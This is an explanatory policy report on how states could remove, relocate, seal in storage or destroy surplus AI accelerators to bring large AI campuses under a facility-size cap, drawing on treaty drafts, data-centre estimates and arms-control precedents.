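# Removing, storing or destroying accelerators to bring AI campuses under a size limit

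## What a limit on site size would leave over

An AI campus is a site with one or more buildings that holds many connected accelerators, which are processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that are built for AI calculations. Companies keep building larger campuses, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. States worried about such models might therefore agree on a facility cap, a limit on the computing power or electrical power of any one site.

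By the time a limit on site size took effect, some campuses would already be far above it. Their owners would have to give up the excess accelerators, and states would have to decide what happens to them. States could move the accelerators to smaller sites, where they would keep running (redistribution). They could keep them intact but idle, under seals and cameras that an outside inspectorate controls (sealed storage). Or they could make them permanently unusable by an agreed method that inspectors can confirm (verified destruction).

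### What a campus contains

Accelerators sit in servers, next to ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and the servers are mounted in racks. In some recent designs, the whole rack is one large server. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists among the most common configurations, joins 72 GPUs in this way. Fast network links connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

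The equipment that powers and cools the computing halls stands around them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that identify an AI data centre in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It estimates the capital cost of a site at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling and other overheads). Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works account for the other $12 billion.

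A removal order has to cover the accelerators, since they provide the computing power. In practice it would probably remove whole servers or racks, which are easier to count and move than loose chips. Covering the site's other equipment is optional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty on AI chips, defines "AI chips" separately from "AI hardware", which also includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. An order that covered only AI chips would leave empty halls with a full-size power connection, ready for new chips.

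Removing only the racks would also change very little that a satellite could see. Epoch AI often estimates a site's IT power from the type and number of its cooling units, which would remain after the racks were gone. Reducing the cooling to match the cap would cost more, but it would slow any refilling and be visible from above. Even this would fail at some sites, such as the campus of about one gigawatt in Indiana that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes as having no external cooling equipment.

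### The sites as they stand

To compare sites that run different chips, analysts convert each site's chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ per second. The table lists the five largest sites by power in Epoch AI's ranking at the end of November 2026, plus a Chinese campus from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is calculated by simple division.

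| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

These are outside estimates. Epoch AI reckons that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, 300 MW below the figure at the end of the month. A baseline declaration, the first inventory against which inspectors would measure all later removals, would need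 a fixed date and a freeze on new installations. Otherwise, the surplus would grow while the parties were counting it.

The wording of the definition of a site could change the surplus by more than any dispute over chip ratings. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and lie, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a location, if more than 25 Gbit/s runs between their servers, or if they work on the same job. An owner facing a cap based on distance could split a campus on paper, or build the second half 11 km away and join the two by fibre.

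The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power in total. Under a cap of 100 MW per site, they could keep at most 9.9 GW, so at least 5.8 GW would have to be removed. The actual amount would be higher because some of the sites are well under 100 MW. These figures cover only part of the world's AI computing capacity, about 46% by Epoch AI's estimate, with a wide range of 30% to 79%.

Delaying a limit would leave more capacity above it. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in electrical power. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028 if it follows the plans Epoch AI has pieced together.

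### One gigawatt under a 100-megawatt cap

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on how to verify AI agreements, uses a ratio of about 10,000 H100e per 10 MW. At that ratio, a campus with 1 GW of IT power holds about 1,000,000 H100e. Under a hypothetical cap of 100 MW, it could keep about 100,000 and would have to give up about 900,000.

The ratio comes from the data sheet of an H100 server, and newer chips do more work per watt. At the ratio of Colossus 2, the same gigawatt would hold about 1.18 million H100e, of which about 1.07 million would have to go. With the Huawei chips at Horinger, it would hold under half a million. Because the cap here limits power, 90% has to go in each case, but the amount of computing power removed differs by a factor of about two and a half.

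A limit on computing power would catch different sites from a limit on electrical power. Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, could keep every chip under a cap of 100,000 H100e but would lose about two fifths of them under a cap of 100 MW. Under a power cap, an owner could also swap old chips for new ones and gain computing power without drawing more electricity. A computing cap would prevent this, but it would lead to disputes over how to rate each chip. Epoch AI rates chips on 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent by the H100's 16-bit rate, 989 trillion operations a second. A chip that gains less than the H100 does from switching to 8-bit arithmetic will score higher on the 16-bit measure than on the 8-bit one.

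The word "power" is also ambiguous. Under Epoch AI's standard assumptions, cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40% to IT power, so if the 100 MW had to cover everything on the site, only about 71 to 83 MW would be left for computing. Because data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, a cap on measured consumption would let an owner keep many more chips installed than a cap on capacity would. The example here uses IT power capacity throughout.

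The surplus of 900,000 H100e is a measure of computing power, so the number of physical chips depends on the model. If they were H100s, inspectors would have to track 900,000 chips in 112,500 eight-GPU servers. By Nvidia's specifications, each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 rack does roughly two and a half times the 8-bit work of an H100, so a rack is worth about 180 H100e. The surplus would then be about 360,000 GPUs in 5,000 racks. At Colossus 2's power per H100e, each rack accounts for about 150 kW of IT power, including its share of the network, so the 5,000 racks would need about 750 MW at any new location. At Epoch AI's average cost, 900 MW of servers and network equipment comes to about $23 billion.

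### How the three courses differ

| Course | Can a state undo it? | Main cost | What inspectors must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Yes, by bringing the chips back | Space, power and cooling at other sites | The chips arrived, and no receiving site has passed the cap |
| Sealed storage | Yes, by breaking the seals | Lost use of the chips, plus guards and inspectors | Every item went into the store and none has left |
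| Verified destruction | No; it must obtain new chips | The remaining value of the hardware | Genuine chips went in and nothing usable came out |

Most of the disagreement is about the second column. An owner, or a state that doubts the agreement will last, wants to get the chips back one day. A rival state worries that this possibility shortens breakout, the time a party would need to leave or break the agreement and rebuild what it gave up before others could respond. The last column matters almost as much, because inspectors' work is timed differently under each option. Destruction requires a lot of checking once, while storage and redistribution require some checking for as long as the agreement lasts.

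States have faced a similar problem with other equipment. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers, known as the JCPOA, Iran removed its excess centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and put them into monitored storage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was responsible for checking that they stayed there.

The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that its parties could hold in Europe. Parties above their limits had to get rid of the excess, mostly by destroying it under inspection.

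In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty let each side carry out inspections on the other's territory for thirteen years.

A facility cap would be closer to the CFE Treaty, which limited the number of weapons, than to the INF Treaty, which banned a category of missile outright. Under an outright ban, a single missile in the wrong place proves a violation. Accelerators would stay legal under a cap, so inspectors who found a truckload of them would have to check it against a count before they could show a violation.

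### The MIRI draft, and what governments have proposed

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published their draft in November 2025. MIRI holds that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Its *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an example of such an agreement, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July. The draft is the fullest text found on how parties should handle the chips, and it covers moving them, verifying that they stay switched off and certifying their destruction.

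The draft's main limit applies to training runs, measured in total operations (FLOP), and it does not cap the size of a site. It prohibits new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and it requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules. A technical body would do the daily work, and each member of the executive council would have a veto.

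To make the limits checkable, the draft requires parties to place every cluster larger than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit rate, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unmonitored clusters are too slow to be much use for cheating.

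A facility cap could do little by itself for MIRI's purposes. A campus reduced to 100,000 H100e would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A cap at that level would slow the very largest training runs, but it could not replace monitoring of what the chips are doing or a limit on training.

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets large data centres stay where they are, in private hands, if they accept monitoring. If chips are in too many places to watch, the technical body can order a party to gather them into fewer. Scher and colleagues favour concentrating chips because this makes them easier to monitor, and easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement. A facility cap with redistribution would instead spread the same chips over more sites. Anyone who borrows MIRI's rules for surplus accelerators therefore needs to account for the fact that they were meant to bring chips together.

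No national government appears to have proposed or adopted a facility cap by December 2026, and nothing made public about the AI dialogue between the United States and China points to one. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The closest proposals come from outside government. Koopmanschap and Barten list two from 2025 that would strictly limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets the limit at 10¹⁹ operations a second, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, sets it at 10²⁰. At the H100's 16-bit rate, those limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and the second is almost exactly what the example campus could keep.

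## Moving accelerators to smaller sites

An owner who must shrink a campus loses least if the surplus accelerators keep running elsewhere. In the example of a 1 GW campus under a 100 MW cap, the 900,000 H100e that must leave cost about $23 billion at average prices for servers and networking. If they were all H100s, they would cost about $28 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. If customers rent the whole surplus around the clock, each dollar of hourly rent per H100e brings in $7.9 billion a year. At an illustrative rate of $2 an hour, the owner would lose nearly $16 billion in revenue from a year without the chips.

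Chips also lose value in storage. If a server stays competitive for five years, a year in a warehouse wastes about a fifth of its price, or $4.6 billion for the whole surplus. Chips at a smaller site lose value at the same rate, but their owners can use them to serve customers and run experiments.

Redistribution also leaves the chips with their owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather chips under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which lets it seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Moving the chips would still cost money, but the government would not have to buy $23 billion of hardware to scrap it.

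Parties that give up less have more reason to sign and less reason to hide chips before the first count. If the cap turns out to be too low, they can also raise it and bring the chips back.

### A transfer, step by step

Article V of the MIRI draft sets out a procedure for moving chips that parties to a facility cap could adapt:

1. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party gives the technical body a register of its clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The party updates the register at least every 90 days.
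2. At least 14 days before moving any chips, at home or abroad, the party notifies the technical body.
3. The technical body approves or refuses the move. Under a facility cap, it would also check at this point that the receiving site has room.
4. Inspectors may watch the transfer, and they have access to the sites, transport hubs and records involved.
5. The technical body can demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage.
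6. For a move between countries, the sender and receiver settle the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.

Most surplus chips would probably stay in their own country, so a facility cap would need inspectors to confirm receipt for domestic moves as well. Inspectors at the receiving site would match serial numbers against the register before the racks went into service. Moving whole racks would make this quicker, because inspectors could seal each rack before it left and, if the seal was intact on arrival, would not have to check the GPUs inside one by one. For a surplus of 5,000 racks with 72 GPUs each, this would avoid individual checks on 360,000 GPUs. At an assumed pace of 50 racks a day, the move would take 100 days.

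The draft's exception for emergency transfers would need tight wording. It lets a party move chips for safety or security reasons and report the transfer afterwards, "as soon as practicable", so an owner might invent emergencies to hide a surplus. The draft also counts surplus chips as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. This suits redistribution well, because a rack on a lorry or in a depot would stay on the register.

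### What the receiving site needs

Each GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 150 kW, far more than an ordinary server hall can supply or cool per rack. The racks are liquid-cooled, so the site needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. Older eight-GPU H100 servers mostly use air cooling and are easier to place. The site also needs a fast internal network, and the owner may have to redesign a layout meant for a much larger cluster.

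A hall with spare power and the right cooling could take racks within weeks. A new site needs a grid connection, transformers and buildings, which commonly take a year or more. Scher and colleagues think that under their own plan, states could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but gathering the chips could take longer because parties might first have to build more capacity.

A new 100 MW site would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding chips, at Epoch AI's average cost for land, buildings and utility works. Nine sites would cost $10.8 billion, less than half the price of the hardware they would house. If that hardware had a five-year life and spent two years in storage, its remaining value would be about $14 billion, closer to the cost of the sites. The parties could avoid this loss by letting the owner run the surplus chips at the old campus until each new site is ready, but that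 would give the owner a reason to build slowly.

If owners filled all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks to a 100 MW cap, they would still need 58 new sites for the remaining chips, at a cost of about $70 billion.

### Ten sites, one model

Nine new 100 MW sites would hold all the surplus accelerators from the example campus, so total computing power would not fall. The owner would have ten sites with about 100,000 H100e each instead of one with a million. This is the central objection to redistribution, and how strong it is depends on how well the ten sites can work together.

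Separating chips across sites hardly affects the running of finished models, because a small group of chips can answer each request. Training a new model is harder to split. In the standard method, groups of chips hold copies of the model, work on different data and combine their results after every step, so one slow link delays all of them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of decentralised computing, cites a delay of 20 milliseconds or more between regions, which adds up when chips wait for each other at every step.

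Researchers have reduced the problem by making the groups communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then shares only the overall change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version from Google, which divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn, so that the links carry a small, steady flow of data. A central program merges whatever has arrived without waiting for groups that have fallen behind.

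Douillard and colleagues compared this method with standard training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). It performed about as well at each size while using roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also worked with two types of Google chip in one run, even though the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest. An owner could therefore put different generations of surplus chips at different sites and use them together.

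Researchers also found an advantage in splitting very large systems. Their real training runs used about a thousand chips, but they simulated 1.2 million, each failing about once a year, so that a chip failed more than once a minute. Standard training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue on fewer chips. Training split across eight separate groups of chips spent 88%. An owner could get the same benefit by dividing up a single campus, so this result is not a reason to disperse chips, but it does suggest that dispersal need not waste much computing power.

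*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested much slower links, using a model of 800 million parameters on eight GPUs with a long text divided among them. Ordinary training ran more than 20 times slower over 300 Mbit/s links than over 100 Gbit/s links. With the researchers' compression, the model learned almost as fast at 300 Mbit/s as at 100 Gbit/s. The test was very small, but two data centres with their own fibre would have far faster links than 300 Mbit/s.

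Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread across sites. Most of the chips can generate attempts independently and need only regular copies of the updated model. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system that sends only the parameters that have changed. In a test, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained in the United States while GPUs elsewhere generated the attempts. Throughput fell by 13.7% when those GPUs were spread from one region to four, in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. A comparison system that sent the full model each time lost 83% of its throughput as sites were added.

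The evidence is thinner at the sizes that would worry a rival state. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds promising results mainly for models of a few billion parameters, and no clear measurements of how costs grow with model size and distance. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), another survey, cites a low-communication method for models of up to 100 billion parameters. None of these works reports training a model across ten sites with 100,000 accelerators each. Still, Douillard and colleagues report that their method compares better with standard training as models grow. A state planning a treaty would be unwise to rely on distance alone to prevent a large training run.

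### Limiting the links

Supporters of redistribution can reply that the parties could control the cables between sites, but the definition of a site would then have to cover networks. Scher and colleagues already count chips working on the same job as one cluster, wherever the chips are. Under that rule, ten linked sites training one model, each at the cap, would count as a single site at ten times the cap.

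Inspectors would then need a bandwidth limit that blocks training but still lets the site serve customers. The 25 Gbit/s threshold that Scher and colleagues use to define a cluster is too high for a 100 MW site's outside connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, which a 25 Gbit/s link could carry in just over five minutes.

A limit based on customers' needs would be tighter. If each of the site's 100,000 H100e produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes per token, the site would send out about 3.2 Gbit/s of text. A link limited to that rate would take about 42 minutes to carry a full copy of the model. Douillard and colleagues exchanged each fragment of the model every 24 steps, so if a step took ten seconds, their method would need to send a full copy every four minutes. The limit would slow it about tenfold, unless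 the owner compressed the updates or exchanged them less often. AuroraRL, which compresses updates in reinforcement learning, sent the changes to an 8-billion-parameter model over a 10 Gbit/s link in a quarter of a second, while the comparison system took 17 seconds to send the full model.

A bandwidth limit would help, but inspectors would also have to check what the links carry. They could attach taps to each site's outside connections and ask the operator to prove that a sample of the traffic came from customers' requests. They would have to check for drives carried in or out as well, since a trillion-parameter model fits on a one-terabyte drive.

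Even with good monitoring, a party that decided to break out could expel the inspectors and reconnect the sites by fibre instead of hauling 5,000 racks back to the old campus. Everyone would see it happen, but the warning time might be days rather than the 100 days that the trucks would need.

### Few sites or many

Redistribution also conflicts with the MIRI draft, which aims to bring chips together. Scher and colleagues argue that because today's chips have weak security features, gathering them in declared facilities is the only feasible option short of destroying existing stocks. By this logic, the parties would do better to keep the gigawatt campus intact and station inspectors there than to divide it into ten sites.

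The conflict gets more serious as the cap gets lower. Scher and colleagues consider data centres above 100,000 H100e hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. The receiving sites in the example are at 100,000. Under a 100 MW cap, Epoch AI's 99 sites would become about 157, which a well-funded inspectorate could probably visit. Under a 10 MW cap, the same chips would need about 1,570 sites, each near the limit of what intelligence services could find. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, which would be hard to arrange for 1,570 sites.

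The location of chips would matter less if they could be controlled remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the necessary security features would take two to five years to develop. They think owners could then, within one or two years, retrofit chips that inspectors already track. Until then, each additional site adds to the inspectors' work.

### Plan A: chips that a rival can reach

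Another way to keep chips in use is to put them where a rival can inspect them and, if necessary, destroy them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is built around this idea. The group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

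Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the project expects to find 98.5%. They then move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a 100 MW site costing $3.8 billion with its chips, that is between $4 million and $38 million.

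Total computing power keeps growing under Plan A. If the deal fails, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, the parties could resume their race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. He proposes that data centres built after the deal be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return both sides to roughly where they started. Surplus accelerators from an existing campus would predate the deal, so a rule aimed at later data centres might not cover them. A state that wanted a facility cap to lengthen breakout time would have to extend the threat of destruction to the sites that received the surplus.

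Critics doubt that governments would accept such a threat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Each power could quickly reach its rival's data centres across the border, but Friedman points out that Canada and Mongolia would bargain for their own interests. He also argues that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make the arrangement stable.

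*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, argues that Plan A gives each side the means to destroy the other's computing power but no agreed way to settle a dispute first. It adds that a country less dependent on AI chips might gain by deliberately starting the destruction. Experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought the plan a significant improvement on the present situation. The plan may be an improvement, but it gives a government little idea of what would happen if its auditors found something suspicious.

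The same critique raises a problem for any plan that monitors links between sites, because optical taps would let governments read what people send to AI systems. According to the critique, Plan A would reserve only 100,000 H100e worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of users' requests, about as much as one site in the example. The Plan A author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred restricting the supply of computing power, which redistribution doesn't change, and thought the restriction alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

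### What moving weapons did to CFE totals

The CFE Treaty's limits applied only as far east as the Ural Mountains. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved large numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces beyond the Urals. This lowered the Soviet total inside the treaty area but not the overall total. The treaty's limits did not cover these weapons because they had left before the first count.

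Other parties objected, and the Soviet Union made a separate political pledge to dispose of some of the equipment. Wallner (1997) reports in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* that the pledge covered 14,500 weapons, which Moscow was to destroy or convert by the end of 1995. Russia, which inherited the task, had completed about a third by then and complained about the cost. In 1996 it promised to finish by 2000, and the other parties cut the cost by letting it, under certain conditions, leave equipment in the open with raised hoods until it decayed. Total holdings did eventually fall, but through the later pledge and several years late.

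An owner could send racks to a country outside the agreement while diplomats were still negotiating. Article V's notice and approval rules would not apply, because they would not yet be in force. The baseline declaration would therefore need to cover the chips a party held on some earlier date, wherever they had gone since.

Transfers within NATO worked differently. After reunification, Germany had to get rid of more weapons than any party except Russia, because it had taken over the East German army's stocks. Wallner notes that it did a substantial part of this by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. The transfers themselves didn't reduce the alliance's total, but the allies had ceilings too. A country already at its limit could accept a German tank only if it got rid of one it had. It would naturally give up its oldest, so the alliance's total could fall while its remaining tanks got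 better.

Nothing similar limited sales outside the treaty area. Belarus stopped its reductions in February 1995, saying that it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them. It resumed in October, after Germany had promised support and the first technical help had arrived. Wallner calls disarming Europe by arming other regions morally questionable at best, though the treaty allowed it.

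A facility cap alone limits the size of each site but not a country's total computing power. Owners can always build another site for relocated chips, so they don't have to retire old ones to make room. If the parties wanted redistribution to reduce computing power, or even to hold it steady, they would also need limits on national totals.

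## Storing accelerators under international seal

An accelerator in a sealed crate cannot take part in a training run, however fast the links between data centres become. Storage therefore avoids the main weakness of redistribution, but it would cost the owner of the example campus nearly $16 billion a year in lost rent.

### The case for storage

Inspectors at a depot only have to check that the chips are still there, whereas at a working data centre they have to find out what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years, but only after building special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. Counting chips requires neither, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI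 Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave.

Scher and colleagues come close to arguing for storage. They expect that owners could bypass remote monitoring on today's chips, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to remain off until better technology arrives. They are writing about chips in declared data centres, so the case for a depot extends their reasoning, and it also borrows from nuclear inspection.

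Storage is also reversible. If secure monitoring technology becomes available in two to five years, the chips can be used again under monitoring. Owners also get their hardware back if the parties raise the cap or the agreement collapses. A government that doubts its rival's good faith would accept storage more readily than scrapping $23 billion of equipment. Storage also needs far less construction than redistribution. At an assumed three square metres per crated rack, including aisles, the 5,000 racks would fit in a warehouse the size of two football pitches.

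Storing chips would also give each party a reason to keep checking on the other, because it could respond to a violation reported by inspectors by taking its own chips out of storage. If the chips had been destroyed, the party would have to build new ones or resort to sanctions or force.

This ability to respond quickly could also make a crisis worse. If both sides could restart within weeks, each would fear that the other would restart first, and a false alarm about a broken seal might lead both to retrieve their accelerators. Article VI of the MIRI draft addresses a related danger by letting the executive council limit chip production to stop parties from building up reserves that would shorten the route to superintelligence after a withdrawal. A depot with 900,000 H100e is such a reserve, even if inspectors monitor it.

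### From rack to crate

If the owner left the surplus chips running until it moved them into storage, the last racks could still be on more than three months after the deadline. On the first day, inspectors would therefore watch the owner cut the power to the surplus racks and would seal the switches.

Inspectors would then check the racks against the baseline declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likens its own version of this work to a bank audit. Its inspectors compare a facility's records with the state's reports and confirm that the nuclear material is present. For chips, the records would include the register of serial numbers and the owner's purchase documents.

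A matching number on a rack does not prove that the rack holds working chips, because an owner could store broken GPUs and keep the good ones. To check for this, inspectors could turn on each rack briefly, with its network cables unplugged, and have every GPU report its serial number and run a short test. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts a chip's private key could fake its location, and the same method might also fake its identity.

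Inspectors would therefore need to open some of the racks. If the owner had hidden 9,000 H100e by putting dummies in 50 of the 5,000 racks, opening 291 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the owner had hidden 900 H100e by putting dummies in only five racks, the same confidence would require opening about 2,250. The parties would have to decide how small a loss the inspections should be able to detect.

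After the check, technicians would drain the coolant, wrap the racks against moisture and pack them in crates with shock sensors. The owner could keep the data drives, which may hold models and customers' files. Inspectors need only the hardware, so storage would expose fewer secrets than monitoring a working data centre.

Each crate would have its own seal. The depot's doors would also be sealed, and cameras would cover the doors and aisles. Because the seals and cameras would work independently, inspectors could rely on one if the other failed. With only one system, a failure would break the inspectors' continuity of knowledge, and they might have to repeat the whole count.

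The interval between inspections should depend on how quickly a thief could do something dangerous. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. Chips might allow less time. Once installed, fifty stolen racks running at half their peak 8-bit rate would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours. Monthly visits would be too infrequent, so the depot would also need cameras and seals that inspectors could check remotely.

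The release rules would have to cover ordinary repairs as well as changes to the cap. A depot could use the transfer procedure in Article V of the MIRI draft, which also forbids salvage from broken chips without permission. If the campus needed a spare GPU, the depot could release one in exchange for the broken one. Without this exchange, an owner could gradually empty the depot by reporting failures.

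### How seals reveal tampering

The simplest seals close a wire or cable around a latch. Anyone who opens the latch has to cut the wire or cable or break the seal, and inspectors look for damage or a substitute seal. Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* describes a device no larger than a coin that lets an inspector check years later whether someone has opened a container.

Inspectors traditionally removed metal cap seals, sent them to headquarters for examination and fitted new ones. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a newer passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot. This seal is gradually replacing the metal caps.

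The COBRA seal uses a fibre-optic cable with many cores, some of which are cut at random when the seal is closed. The inspector shines a light through the cable and photographs the pattern, then compares it with a new photograph on the next visit. A forger would have to reproduce the random cuts. The IAEA uses about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually together with metal caps.

Electronic seals also use fibre-optic cable. Inspectors can read them remotely and link them to video, so that if a seal records an opening, they know which part of the video to watch. The agency has begun to replace its older electronic seals with a new model, which is already in use at eight facilities in four states. In 2024 it finished designing a wireless version, which would suit a depot with thousands of crates.

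In dense storage, the agency can use a laser curtain instead of sealing every container. The curtain detects anyone who enters a defined area, and by the end of 2024 the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states. A chip depot could put a curtain around each block of crates and keep the individual seals as a second check.

None of these devices can stop a government from opening the depot. A seal records access, and inspectors must visit to check a passive seal. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the head of the IAEA wanted inspectors to begin their next visit to Iran by checking whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing, which they could not know until Iran let them in. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reported in September that the agency was still seeking action over Iran's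 failure to meet its safeguards obligations.

Remote reading of the seals shortens the delay in detecting a breach, but only while the connection works. A host state can cut the power and the data link as it opens the doors. Inspectors would know that something was wrong, but they might have to wait for a visit, or for satellite pictures of lorries, to learn whether the cause was theft or a power cut. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for restoring the signal and admitting inspectors, after which the other parties could treat the outage as a violation.

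### The size of the inspectorate

In 2025, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2023, the agency counted 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras, and its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field.

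Putting one seal on each of the 5,000 racks from the example campus would take about a fifth as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. A cap of 100 MW would remove at least 5.8 GW from the sites that Epoch AI tracks. At 150 kW per rack, that is nearly 39,000 racks, more than the number of seals the IAEA verified that year. If the example campus's surplus were older hardware, in the form of 112,500 H100 servers, inspectors would have to seal pallets or whole rooms instead of individual servers.

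A depot is easier to watch than a nuclear plant because almost nothing in it should move. The IAEA already uses image-recognition software to review camera footage at seven facilities in Canada, which saves inspectors considerable time. The agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other field systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, by a measure that compares failures with uses. If 5,000 electronic seals each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, about five would fail. With the second layer of seals or cameras, inspectors would not have to treat each fault as a possible theft.

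Monitoring would cost little compared with leaving the chips idle. The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) put the added cost of all the agency's work under the JCPOA, including continuous surveillance of stored centrifuges, at €9.2 million a year. Even at ten times that cost, monitoring a chip depot would come to less than 1% of the $16 billion in lost rent.

### Where to keep the crates

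Storing the racks at the campus would be cheapest. They would travel only a few hundred metres, with less risk of damage and a shorter chain of custody. But the company's staff or its government could seize them within hours, and would only have to move them next door to return them to their original halls.

Storing the chips in a separate national depot would take them out of the company's control. Government guards could stop a company from cheating on its own, which matters if the state wants to comply and the company does not. They would not stop the state itself, which could order them to open the doors. The main benefit to a rival state would be that moving the chips back out would require a convoy, which satellites might see.

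Several owners could share one depot, which would need fewer inspectors than separate storage at every campus. It would also be a single target. A rival that saw crates leaving could try to destroy the remaining chips before anyone installed them. That threat might deter a breakout, but it would also make governments reluctant to keep all their chips in one place.

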